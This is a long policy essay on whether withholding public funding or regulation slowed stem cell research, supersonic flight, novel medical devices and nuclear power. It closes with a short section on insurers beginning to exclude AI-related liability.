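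Wisconsin's patents are another possible reason for the American lag. Thomson patented the discovery in the United States through the university's patent foundation. Furman and colleagues note that other countries did not grant the patents, so American laboratories faced a legal restriction that foreign ones did not. The patents did not change in 2001, and Furman and colleagues argue that they should therefore not distort a before-and-after comparison. But a patent on a new technique affects more people as its use spreads, so the patents could have increasingly held back Americans in the same years as the funding limit.

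### What companies did

Simcha Jong and Hsini Huang found that private companies' own projects declined after the limit, even though companies did not need federal permission or money to use new stem cell lines. If companies had simply replaced public research, their projects should have continued or even grown.

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, followed company projects in cell therapy, which treats patients with living cells. In 2002, American companies moved 26 new projects into preclinical or clinical trials, and foreign companies moved five. In 2005, American companies started 10 and foreign companies 24. By 2006, American companies were ahead again. Of the projects that began in 2001–2003, 92 percent of the American ones failed, compared with 85 percent of the foreign ones. Among projects that began before 2001, the American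 failure rate was slightly lower than the foreign one.

Huang and Jong think companies were relying on public science. Companies expect university scientists to help solve development problems, and they hire people trained at universities. Investors and manufacturing partners also treat public funding as a sign that a field is promising, so when the government withdraws, private investors may withdraw too. This is the best evidence in the stem cell case that withholding public money can slow a technology that private investors want, but it comes from an industry that depends heavily on university laboratories, whereas frontier AI developers pay for most of their own research.

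The evidence is weaker than the headline numbers suggest, however:

- The failure rates come from 52 American and 27 foreign projects, and if four more American projects had succeeded, the two rates would have been equal.
- American universities' share of cell therapy deals fell from 16 to 10 percent after 2000, but the number of those deals went from 10 to 11. The share fell because companies were making more deals without universities.
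- Most cell therapies use adult cells, which the policy did not restrict. Huang and Jong read the drop as a spillover from one kind of stem cell research to the rest, but something else could have hurt American biotechnology companies in those years.

Sources differ on when American projects recovered. Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019), a summary of the research, says that they rose again when Obama lifted the limit in 2009. The working paper shows American companies back in the lead in 2006 and credits the states. The published version, *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), covers 570 projects, and its summary says that the effect reversed as the outlook for public funding recovered. If companies returned in 2006, it was while the federal limit was still in force. California's vote may have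 reassured them before most of the money arrived, which would support the idea that investors respond to signals as well as to grants.

Neither the federal limit nor its repeal made much difference to Geron. The company kept paying for Thomson's research after 2001, then developed the first treatment from human embryonic stem cells to be tested in people, for patients with spinal cord injuries. The Food and Drug Administration cleared the trial in January 2009, before Obama lifted the limit, and doctors treated the first patient in October 2010. Geron ended the program in November 2011, saying that capital was scarce and that it would concentrate on cancer drugs. By then, federal money had been available for new stem cell lines for more than two years. The cost of a long trial and doubt about when it would pay off were bigger obstacles for Geron than the funding policy.

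### Cells without embryos

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team at Kyoto University made mouse skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team and a group at the University of Wisconsin announced that they had done the same with human skin cells. Biologists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells. The method destroys no embryos, so the 2001 limit on federal funding did not apply to it, and Bush had already ordered the NIH in June 2007 to support research of this kind.

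The breakthrough on the alternative method came from Japan, where the American funding limit did not apply, so it does not show that the limit pushed scientists toward a better method. The policy may still have made the alternative more attractive to Americans and helped it spread after 2007.

Reprogrammed cells did not immediately replace embryonic stem cells. The early method used viruses that could cause cancer, so the first reprogrammed cells were unsuitable for patients. Löser and colleagues found 512 papers on reprogrammed human cells through 2011, and 392 of them also used embryonic cells, often to check that the reprogrammed cells behaved the same way. Federally funded research on the alternative therefore still depended on knowledge from the restricted field. If the 2001 limit had stopped embryonic research worldwide, scientists would have had more trouble judging whether reprogramming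 worked.

### Funding after the repeal

After the repeal, the NIH issued new guidelines in July 2009, and opponents soon sued. They argued that research on the cells was inseparable from the destruction of embryos and that the Dickey Amendment therefore prohibited funding it. A federal court stopped the funding on August 23, 2010. The halt lasted until September 9, but the lawsuit continued until the Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2013. For more than three years, American scientists with federal grants could not be sure that the money would continue. Publication counts show no collapse in American research. Löser and colleagues found that Americans led 41 percent of the world's papers in the field in 2011.

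In January 2026 the NIH moved back toward withholding funding. It ended funding for research on fetal tissue from elective abortions. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, cited declining use and better alternatives in *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*. The NIH also asked for public comment on whether newer methods could reduce or replace the remaining research on embryonic stem cells, according to an NIH announcement (2026). It stopped accepting new embryonic stem cell lines for its list of those eligible for funding, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). Scientists may still use the lines already on the list, and the ban on using NIH money to derive new ones remains, according to *NIH Proposes Embryonic Stem Cell Research Shift to Put Patients First* (2026), a statement from HHS,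 the NIH's parent department.

Like the 2001 policy, the pause allows federal money for old lines and none for new ones. It should matter less this time, because the list had 200 lines by 2013, compared with 21 usable ones under Bush, and scientists can also use reprogrammed cells. Ending all federal funding for embryonic stem cells would go further than Bush did. Under Bush, private donors and a few states replaced a federal contribution of $24 million a year. The NIH was spending $146 million by 2012, so American scientists would have to find several times as much money.

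## The 1971 funding cut and the 1973 ban on supersonic flight

Donors and state governments could replace the federal money for stem cells partly because the amount was small. An American supersonic airliner needed hundreds of millions of dollars, and when Congress stopped paying for one in 1971, no private investor took over. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The FAA has also never set a takeoff and landing noise limit for new supersonic aircraft, which the law requires before the agency can approve a new design.

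Of these decisions, only the funding cut and the lack of a noise limit count as withholding; the 1973 ban does not. Each decision blocked something different, though people who argue that Washington killed supersonic travel often treat them as one.

| What the government did | What it stopped | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ended funding for Boeing's airliner (1971) | Work on two prototypes | Private funding; the British-French Concorde |
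| Banned civil supersonic flight over land (1973) | Supersonic speed on domestic routes | Ocean routes; authorized test flights |
| Set no airport noise limit for new supersonic designs | Final approval of a new aircraft | Design work and test flights |

### Who would pay for Boeing's airliner

President Kennedy announced the program on June 5, 1963, a day after Pan Am revealed that it had taken options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. Kennedy wanted the government to pay 75 percent of the cost, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers to pay the rest. Within two weeks General Electric (GE) and three other companies told the FAA that they doubted they could take part on those terms, as Bugos recounts in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (1976). By the time Boeing and GE won the prototype contracts at the end of 1966,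 the federal share had risen to 90 percent.

The companies were wary because they expected no profit for 15 years, and because developing the aircraft would cost considerably more than the combined worth of the divisions that would build it and its engines. Airlines had just spent billions of dollars on their first jets and were about to order the Boeing 747. Opponents of the program concluded that an aircraft its makers would not pay for was probably not worth having.

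The design also got worse. Boeing had won the design competition largely because of a wing that swung back at high speed, but in October 1968 it switched to a fixed wing, which would make the sonic boom about 40 percent stronger and require longer runways. The estimated price of each aircraft had already risen from $10–15 million in 1963 to $37 million. In *Make America Boom Again*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Dourado and Hammond (2016) add that Boeing never found a way to make the titanium airframe and that the prototype's noise was about twice the original specification.

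In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 against more money for the program, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. The government had already spent $864 million. NZPA-Reuter reported that finishing and testing two prototypes by the end of 1973 would take the $134 million that the Senate had just refused and another $350 million. On those figures, an investor could have taken over the project for about a third of its total cost. Other estimates of the cost to finish ran from $200 million to $1 billion.

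No investor took over funding the supersonic transport program. Its head, William Magruder, had asked a group of California and New York banks for the money but expected them to refuse. An American television network reported a $1 billion offer from Japanese industry, which officials in Tokyo denied. Boeing's executive in charge said the company was out of the project. Bugos found that an attempt to continue on a purely commercial basis failed because airlines, manufacturers and financiers were not interested.

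In May 1971 the House reversed itself and voted 201 to 195 to continue funding the supersonic transport (Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*). Boeing and GE wanted the government to reimburse their termination costs before they restarted work. GE also wanted it to pay 100 percent of the new project, according to a history on GE's website, Rick Kennedy's *The Greatest Program That Never Was* (2019). A week later the Senate voted 58 to 37 to end the program for good (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

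Private investors then got most of their money back. The House's bill to close the program included $52.1 million for Boeing and $33.2 million for GE to cover their share of the costs. Airlines recovered $58.5 million they had put at risk, although their contracts ruled out any refund. Taxpayers paid nearly all of the program's roughly $1 billion cost.

Unlike the 2001 limit on stem cell funding, the cut therefore stopped American work in its field completely, ending development of a supersonic airliner. But it is poor evidence about technologies that private investors want, because the companies with the most to gain would not put up even a tenth of the money when Congress gave them a second chance. Meanwhile, the British, French and Soviet governments kept paying for their own aircraft.

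The public money may have slowed other work. Rick Kennedy writes that GE was committed to the supersonic engine and so did not compete to power the first 747, the aircraft that made long flights affordable. After the cancellation GE laid off 1,500 people near Cincinnati, but it then built engines for later 747s and, with a French partner, some of the best-selling jet engines in history.

### What a sonic boom is and which routes the ban closed

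An aircraft in flight pushes air aside, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound. If the aircraft is faster than sound, it outruns these pressure waves and they pile up into a cone behind it. The angle φ between the cone's side and the flight path depends only on the Mach number M, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound:

sin φ = 1/M

At Mach 2, Concorde's cruising speed, the angle is 30 degrees. People on the ground hear a bang as the cone passes over them. The aircraft produces this boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it breaks the sound barrier.

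According to Dourado and Hammond, a sonic boom affects a strip about one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, so an aircraft at 52,000 feet leaves a strip about 50 miles wide. Between New York and Los Angeles, that strip covers some 125,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States, about 14 million people would live there and hear the boom on every flight. The boom's pressure falls with the three-quarter power of distance, so doubling the altitude reduces it by only about 40 percent.

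Engineers measure a sonic boom by how much it raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Concorde's was 1.94 at cruise, according to NASA data in the Heritage Foundation's *It’s Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again*. Repeated booms of 5 may chip paint on plasterboard ceilings, but the usual problem is annoyance. In 1964 the FAA had military aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see how people would react (BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026)). The strongest reached about 2 pounds per square foot. An FAA report claimed that the overwhelming majority of residents felt they could learn to live with the booms, but angry residents had by then forced the tests to end early.

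The Noise Control Act of 1972 ordered the FAA to regulate aircraft noise and sonic booms but did not require a ban. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorization, which it gives mainly for tests in designated areas. Researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, so the agency limited speed instead of noise. The Heritage Foundation suspects that the rule was meant more to save face than to protect the public. The earlier cancellation of Boeing's aircraft may have made the decision easier, but the public reaction to the sonic boom tests in Oklahoma City was sufficient reason for the ban.

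The ban ruled out supersonic speed on every domestic route, including New York to Los Angeles, which an aircraft at Mach 2 could fly in about two hours. It also applied to the overland part of international flights, such as the first thousand miles from Chicago toward London. In 1978 the FAA extended the rule to offshore aircraft whose sonic booms would reach the American coast. Flights between coastal cities and Europe or Asia could still go supersonic once they were far enough out to sea.

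### Why Concorde lost money

Concorde was in service from 1976 to 2003, mostly on routes that the ban left open. Britain first estimated that a supersonic airliner would cost at most £95 million to develop. By 1975 Concorde had cost £1,096 million, and Dourado and Hammond put the full cost with interest at £4.26 billion, or $27 billion in 2016 dollars. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, 14 of which carried passengers. The only buyers were British Airways and Air France, whose government owners gave them no choice, according to American Heritage.

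Concorde made about 81,000 flights. Spreading its $27 billion development cost over them gives $333,000 a flight, or more than $3,300 per passenger each way even with all 100 seats full. The average round trip cost more than $15,000 in 2016 dollars, so recovering the development cost would have taken nearly half the fare, before the cost of fuel.

Concorde used about three times as much fuel per seat as a 747. Its range was also limited. In 1963 Britain and France found that their joint design would fall 500 miles short of New York on a flight from Paris. The final version could cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific, so the ocean routes that stayed open to it were mostly those between Europe and the east coast of America.

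Concorde had trouble filling its roughly 100 seats even on transatlantic routes. In 1982 Air France suspended its half-empty flights from Paris to Washington and Mexico City after losses of nearly $5 million a year. British Airways kept 14 round trips a week between London and New York and three to Washington. The airline later made an operating profit on Concorde, but taxpayers had already paid to develop the aircraft.

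Airport noise also limited where Concorde could fly. The United States did not let it land until 1976, and the New York port authority kept it out of Kennedy airport for at least another six months. These restrictions affected the most valuable route, regardless of the rules on flying over land.

Sources disagree on how much the overland ban added to these troubles. Airlines had placed more than 70 orders for Concorde and canceled nearly all of them. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Boeing Abandon Supersonic Jetliner Project* (1999) reported that the market disappeared soon after the ban, while Dourado and Hammond blame the oil crisis. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect and well before oil prices jumped that autumn. The two airlines could anticipate the ban, so it may have influenced them, but they could also anticipate what the aircraft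 would cost to run.

Permission to fly supersonic over American land would have given Concorde more routes and perhaps a longer production run. But the plane would still have burned as much fuel per seat, and fuel cost far more after 1973. Dourado and Hammond, who want to repeal the ban, concede that the ban "merely contributed" to Concorde's commercial failure.

### Ocean routes after 1973

The best evidence that the 1973 ban was not the only obstacle to supersonic travel is that nobody replaced Concorde on ocean routes. The rule allowed supersonic flights over the ocean between New York and London or Los Angeles and Tokyo, but for decades no private company built an aircraft for them.

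NASA paid for the most serious attempt. From 1990 it worked with Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and two engine makers on an airliner that would carry 300 people from Los Angeles to Tokyo in 4 hours and 20 minutes, instead of about 10 hours. NASA spent an estimated $1.6 billion. As late as 1997, industry studies predicted a market for 1,000 to 1,500 of the aircraft. In the fall of 1998 Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, said it did not expect to build the airliner until perhaps 2020, and began cutting the project's staff. Its program manager told the Los Angeles Times that it was not clear the company could make a "salable" airliner.

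NASA ended its funding a few months later, in early 1999, and moved the money to the space station and other programs. Boeing had lost interest while the government was still offering more than $500 million for a prototype engine, so NASA's cut cannot explain why Boeing left. Boeing was also under pressure from the Asian financial crisis and its own production problems, and might have dropped even a better project.

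An ocean-only aircraft is an imperfect test of the overland ban, because the ban reduced its likely sales. Without the ban, the same aircraft might have flown to Tokyo one day and from New York to San Francisco the next. But the Pacific was the largest remaining market for faster flights, with the longest journeys to shorten, and the industry's own forecasts for it were optimistic. If Boeing could not build a profitable business there with NASA paying for most of the research, overland routes would have had to add a great many sales to change the result.

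In 1973, a congressional subcommittee argued that private capital would pay for a supersonic airliner once technical progress made one attractive enough, and that the government should offer no subsidy in the meantime. Boom Supersonic, a privately funded Colorado startup, began designing an airliner in the 2010s, when the ban was still in force and the FAA had no airport noise limit for it to meet.

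### The case that the ban closed off small jets

Dourado and Hammond answer that the evidence from ocean routes concerns the wrong aircraft. They think governments made a mistake in starting with large airliners, and that a private industry would have started with small jets for the rich. Manufacturers learn by building, so early customers who pay a high price finance the improvements that later make the product affordable. Tesla used the same strategy, selling an expensive electric sports car before cheaper models.

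Gulfstream, which makes business jets, told the FAA that only 25 percent of small civil aircraft operations take place over water. In 2001 a National Research Council committee judged that small supersonic jets would need to fly over land, and estimated demand at 200 or more over ten years. Other estimates collected by Dourado and Hammond range from 180 jets over ten years to 600 over twenty. In a survey of business jet operators, most put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero under the ban and at 50 percent without it.

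A ban on part of a market can stop development altogether, because fewer buyers have to cover the same development cost. Suppose a supersonic business jet costs $4 billion to develop. With 200 buyers, each has to contribute $20 million toward that cost. If the ban leaves only the quarter of the market that flies over water, the remaining 50 buyers have to contribute $80 million each, and many of them would drop out at that price.

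This argument is stronger than the claim that the ban killed Concorde. It probably explains part of the delay since the 1990s, but it is weaker for the earlier decades. Dourado and Hammond want to replace the ban with a noise limit, but any limit the public would have accepted in 1973 would have grounded every supersonic aircraft anyone knew how to build. In 2012, NASA-funded researchers were still reporting wind tunnel tests of models whose booms would have a perceived loudness of about 79 decibels, compared with 105 to 110 for a typical Concorde boom.

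The FAA's choice to limit speed rather than noise may have delayed quieter supersonic aircraft. A manufacturer that found a quieter shape could have sold it under a noise limit, but under the speed limit it first had to persuade the FAA to change the rule, so it had much less reason to look. NASA and Gulfstream did some of the research anyway, and it is hard to know how much sooner the work would have succeeded if manufacturers had been free to sell the result.

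Other parts of the argument are less convincing:

- Many of the demand studies came from Gulfstream, Aerion and other companies that wanted to sell such jets.
- Aerion itself spent years on a supersonic business jet and closed in 2021 when it could not raise more money. The ban may have put investors off, but so may the cost.
- Boom skipped the supposed entry point. It went straight to an airliner with 60 to 80 seats and attracted orders from large airlines while the ban was still in force.
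- Manufacturers learn to build aircraft more cheaply, but experience does much less to reduce the drag that makes supersonic flight burn so much fuel.

Dourado later went further in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, blaming the ban for the fact that airliners are now slower than the Boeing 707 was in 1958. But airliners are no faster over the oceans, where the ban has never applied. Without the ban, a few hundred wealthy owners might have had supersonic jets by the 2010s. Cheap supersonic travel for everyone else would have depended on whether the lessons from building those jets carried over to large aircraft, and nobody has shown that they would have.

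### The missing airport noise limit

Federal law requires the FAA to set noise rules before it certifies a new aircraft design. For ordinary jets, these rules limit takeoff and landing noise, but the FAA has never written such limits for supersonic aircraft after Concorde. A new supersonic aircraft would need them even if it cruised quietly or never flew over land, so their absence was an obstacle on ocean routes too.

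The FAA came close several times. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the history:

- In 1978 the agency said that it lacked the technical information to set limits for future supersonic aircraft, but that it would not certify any that were louder than the rules for ordinary jets allowed at the time.
- It asked manufacturers for information in 1986 and proposed in 1990 to apply the ordinary limits. In 1994 it withdrew the proposal, saying that it needed more research.
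- Congress told it in 2018 to write the rules. It proposed some in 2020, then turned to negotiating a common standard through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel.

The FAA withheld regulation in the strict sense, because it left unwritten a rule that the law required for approval. The missing rule would affect development through the engines, since a manufacturer needs to know the noise limit before it can settle how big they should be. The noise power of a jet exhaust rises with roughly the eighth power of its speed, while thrust rises with the square. Slowing the exhaust by a quarter and enlarging it to keep the same thrust therefore cuts the noise power by about four-fifths. But the exhaust then needs nearly 80 percent more area, and a wider engine creates more drag at supersonic speed.

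From 1978 onward, FAA policy was that a supersonic aircraft would have to be as quiet as an ordinary new jet, which gave manufacturers a rough idea of the noise limits they would face. But the limits for ordinary jets tightened over the years, and the agency planned to apply those in force when it certified the aircraft. A company starting a ten-year project had to guess how strict the limits would be when it finished. NASA's engineers made such a guess in the 1990s, when they designed components to meet the noise and emissions standards they expected in 2010.

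The missing limit therefore probably added to the risk without stopping any particular aircraft. No manufacturer has had a finished supersonic airliner held up by it, whereas federal standards kept Zoox from charging passengers for rides in a working driverless taxi. Boeing's doubts in 1998 were about sales and technology. Any harm fell on startups that had to explain to investors why the government had no test for their product to pass, and no study has measured that harm.

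Since 2018, the law has required the FAA to propose noise limits for an individual aircraft if its manufacturer applies for approval before general rules exist. Nobody has yet used this route for a supersonic airliner, but the agency can no longer block an application simply by doing nothing.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

Two experimental aircraft have made it easier to drop the ban. One of them, Boom's XB-1, is a small jet that broke the sound barrier in January 2025 under a special authorization. On February 10 it demonstrated Mach cutoff, a technique for flying supersonic without the boom reaching the ground.

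The technique works because sound travels at about 770 miles an hour in the warmer air near the ground but only about 660 in the cold air at cruising altitude. As the shock wave descends, it speeds up and bends away from the ground. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back upward before reaching the ground. In still air the limit is about 770 divided by 660, or Mach 1.17. Dourado and Hammond give Mach 1.2 at 35,000 feet. Wind and temperature shift the limit, so the operator has to calculate the highest safe speed from the weather along each route.

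NASA's X-59 is shaped so that the shock waves from its nose, wings and tail do not merge on the way down, and people below should hear a soft thump. This design could allow much higher speeds over land than Mach cutoff does. NASA is flight-testing the aircraft and plans to use it to study how communities react to the sound.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. His order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), blames "outdated and overly restrictive regulations" for more than 50 years without supersonic flight over land. That is fair for domestic routes, but the order leaves out the economics that kept airlines from buying Concorde for the routes it could fly.

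In the summer of 2026, the FAA proposed legalizing supersonic flight over land if the pressure rise at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom at cruise was nearly 18 times as strong. The agency based the limit on NASA flight tests of Mach cutoff and on a 1980 study of faint secondary booms that Concorde caused in New England. An operator would have to show, through measurements or modeling, that it could stay within the limit. It would then no longer need permission for each flight or area.

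The time saved would be modest compared with what Concorde could have saved. Boom Supersonic estimates that flying this way would cut Los Angeles to Washington from 4 hours 35 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes, and Miami to Seattle from 5 hours 15 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes. Airlines would have to decide whether saving 80 or 95 minutes is worth the extra fuel, since drag rises steeply around the speed of sound.

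The X-59's quieter boom would still be illegal for airlines if it exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot. The FAA says it needs more research before it allows audible booms of any kind. It plans to address them in a second rule, which would set final limits for cruising, takeoff and landing. ICAO's environmental committee endorsed a takeoff and landing standard in February 2025, and the FAA intends to consider it. ICAO does not expect to finish a standard for quiet booms until 2031, so the FAA has decided not to wait for it.

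Neither American rule is final in late 2026, and the 1973 ban remains in force. The FAA has published the first proposal and aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to its page *Supersonic Flight*, last updated in July. Trump's order set a deadline of June 6, 2027, for the noise standards. Congress could also lift the ban through Senator Ted Budd's Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, which has cleared the Senate commerce committee with support from both parties, according to Budd's office.

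The first rule would change little by itself. The FAA does not expect it to prompt any manufacturer to apply for aircraft approval, because the airport limits would still be missing. The only savings the agency has quantified are about $2.4 million in paperwork for test authorizations.

The repeal will test Dourado and Hammond's argument better than historical evidence can. If the ban kept small supersonic jets off the market, companies should start raising money for them soon after the rules are final, as long as the second rule allows speeds that buyers will pay for. If Boom's airliner remains the main project and still struggles to pay for itself, fuel and development costs were probably the larger obstacle.

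## Why unclear rules make some investors wait and others hurry

Aerion could not raise enough money for a supersonic business jet while the FAA had no noise limit for it to meet, but Waymo raised billions of dollars while Congress failed to pass a law on driverless cars. Economists theorize that uncertainty about a rule might stop one investor and not another, depending largely on what a company would lose by waiting to find out what the rule will be.

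### The value of waiting

Business schools teach managers to invest when a project's expected returns, discounted for the time they take to arrive, exceed its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule is wrong when the company cannot get its money back and could put off the decision. A steel plant can only make steel, so it will not sell for much if demand for steel falls. A company that builds now gives up the chance to see how demand changes first, and Pindyck counts that lost chance as part of the plant's cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) set out the full theory in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

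Suppose a company is considering a project that costs 100, and lawmakers will settle the rules for it in a year. There is a 60 percent chance of a favorable rule, under which the project returns 150, and a 40 percent chance of a rule that cuts the return to 60. The average return is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 60 = 114, so investing now gains 14 on average. If the company waits, it can invest after a favorable rule and stay out after a bad one. It then has a 60 percent chance of gaining 50, which is worth 30 next year, or about 27 today at a 10 percent discount rate. The company should wait, even though investing now would make money on average.

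Competition can reverse this. If rivals would take 30 percent of the return while the company waits, even a favorable rule leaves it with 105, a gain of 5. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 5 ÷ 1.1, or under 3, so the company should invest now, although the rule is just as uncertain as before. Waiting becomes the worse choice once rivals would take more than about 16 percent of the return.

| Change to the example | Value of investing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
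|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 27 | Wait |
| Rivals take 30 percent during the wait | 14 | 3 | Invest now |
| The rule takes eight years to arrive | 14 | 14 | Neither |
| If the rule is bad, the company can use what it built for something else worth 95 | 28 | 27 | Invest now |
| Rivals take 30 percent, and a bad rule would also cost a company that had invested 50 in its other business | −6 | 3 | Wait |

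The eight-year case is the most relevant to withholding regulation. Companies have a reason to wait if a legislature may act next year, but not if nobody expects it to act. Congress has been debating driverless cars for nine years, and a company that had waited for the outcome would still be waiting. The eight-year case also understates the argument for going ahead, because it leaves out what the company would earn before the rule arrived.

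The theory has some empirical support. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that it explained the size and timing of investments in Canadian copper mines better than the business school rule did. The theory can also set a high bar for investing at once. In Pindyck's example, a factory has to be worth about 70 percent more than it costs. But copper miners wait for prices, which they cannot control, while a company waiting for a law can lobby for the one it wants. The company may have more influence if it already has customers who would object to losing the product, which gives it another reason to hurry.

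### The first medical device of its kind

The best measurement of how unclear rules burden a company comes from medical devices. Makers of high-risk devices need the FDA's approval before they can sell them. Ariel Dora Stern, then an economist at Harvard Business School, studied approvals from 1977 to 2007. The sample had 847 approvals in 249 product codes, the FDA's device categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). For each category, Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014) compares how long the first device spent in the approval process with how long the next company's device did.

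The first entrant took 34 percent (7.2 months) longer than the follower to win approval, which implies about 28 months for the first entrant and 21 for the follower. By contrast, earlier research on drugs had found that the first company had an advantage. Stern put the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market, as Fierce Biotech's *Study* reported. In the example above, an extra cost of 7 percent would halve the value of investing now.

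Stern found that technological novelty, which reviewers might need time to understand, had little to do with why new devices took longer to approve. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1983, and from 1998 it gave some modified versions new product codes. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that those versions were still slow to win approval, although the agency had years of experience with the technology.

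Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent after the FDA published formal guidance on what applications should contain and how it would judge them. The drop was 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents, 5.5 for other stents inside blood vessels, 4.9 for catheters that destroy small areas of tissue, and 2.8 for heart valves. Some of this may reflect experience, since an agency is more likely to write guidance after it has seen several applications, but the defibrillators suggest that experience alone is not enough.

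Smaller companies were less willing to go first. Private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14 percent of follow-on devices but only 7 percent of new ones. Stern's sample includes only approved devices, so it leaves out any that companies never attempted. The total effect on development could therefore be larger than a seven-month delay.

Unlike these companies, which needed permission, digital health companies can sometimes hurry to market and sort out the rules later, because it is often unclear whether an app is a medical device. *Stuck in translation*, a 2023 interview study, found that drug companies tended to hold back in that situation, while startups launched products without first contacting a regulator. One startup's chief executive still did not know which class of device to choose, and had heard from other startups that it was best to avoid heavily regulated routes.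 Some interviewees thought the drug companies' caution made the field less responsible, because it left more of the work to companies with weaker safety procedures.

The last row of the table shows why the two kinds of company might behave differently. A drug company that offends its regulator puts its other products at risk, so it may do better to wait even if rivals take part of the market, whereas a startup has no other products to lose. Uber's decision to run its cars in San Francisco without a $150 permit followed a logic similar to the startup's. We can't tell from the interviews how common either response is.

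Small companies would benefit from lower approval costs as well as clearer rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied cases in which the FDA lowered its requirements for some types of device and left others alone. More and better devices followed, especially from smaller and less experienced companies, so the cost of approval was itself an obstacle. Severe injuries did not increase, and they fell where manufacturers faced a higher risk of lawsuits. Liability seems to have replaced some of the FDA's oversight.

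### Reactor builders who asked for a law

Liability under general law was enough to worry the companies that planned to build American nuclear reactors in the 1950s. Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers could not calculate the risk of a disaster and would sell no more than $60 million of cover. *Limiting Liability* (Welch 1986) describes a 1957 report in which the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a large accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Insurance would have paid for less than 1 percent of the property damage.

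Companies told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they could not continue on those terms. A federal judge later collected their testimony in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (W.D.N.C. 1977). Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, said the company could not go ahead with its test reactor in Pennsylvania. Francis McCune of GE said he would have to recommend stopping work on Dresden, an early commercial plant, if Congress ended its session without passing a law. Welch, who opposed the law, writes that GE threatened to leave the nuclear field. In the court opinion, McCune does not go that far, though he does advise against any comparable project.

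The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy $60 million of private insurance. The government promised another $500 million, and victims of an accident could recover at most $560 million in total. The cap has since risen to about $16.3 billion, and the industry now supplies the money. Each site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor before a 5 percent surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The largest payout so far, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, was about $71 million.

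The witnesses wanted the law and had reason to exaggerate. Better evidence comes from 1975, when the act was nearing expiry. A utility in Sacramento found that engineers and manufacturers were demanding the right to cancel their contracts if a new plant did not get its construction permit by August 1, 1977, and Congress had not renewed the act. Ingersoll-Rand, which made key components, said it would stop supplying nuclear plants. Suppliers like these earned little from reactors, but a lawsuit after an accident could have ruined them. A vice president of Duke Power, which was building two plants in the Carolinas, said he would recommend going ahead without the act, but he doubted that suppliers and investors would agree.

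The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in 1978 that private companies would probably not have built the plants without a limit on liability. The act's defenders had suggested that the government would otherwise have built reactors itself, but the court called this speculation and irrelevant to the lawsuit. The possibility still matters for the pace of the technology, since a government program might have replaced at least some of the private one.

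By 1986 four other countries, Switzerland, Japan, South Africa and West Germany, had nuclear power plants even though they had unlimited liability for nuclear accidents. But unlimited liability may not deter a company that expects its government to rescue it. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, the Japanese government had to provide money.

The act probably did speed up private reactor building in the late 1950s, although nobody can say by how much, because Congress gave the companies what they wanted before they had to carry out their threat. Its sponsors expected the industry to need the protection for only ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065, and the industry still calls it a prerequisite for new reactors. Insurers now offer $500 million in coverage, which is less in real terms than the $60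 million they offered in 1957 (about $690 million in 2025 dollars).

### Insurers and AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson liability cap. If one of their models contributes to a disaster, victims can sue under general law, and the developer could owe more than it is worth. Insurers are also starting to withdraw from AI risks, as they once did from nuclear risks. Ordinary American property and liability policies still exclude nuclear risks.

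Until recently most insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that this began to change in January 2026. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most general business liability policies, introduced optional clauses on generative AI. One of them excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Insurers worry that one error can produce many claims at once. For example, a badly calibrated AI system that inspects products on an assembly line can approve thousands of defective units before anyone notices. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices.

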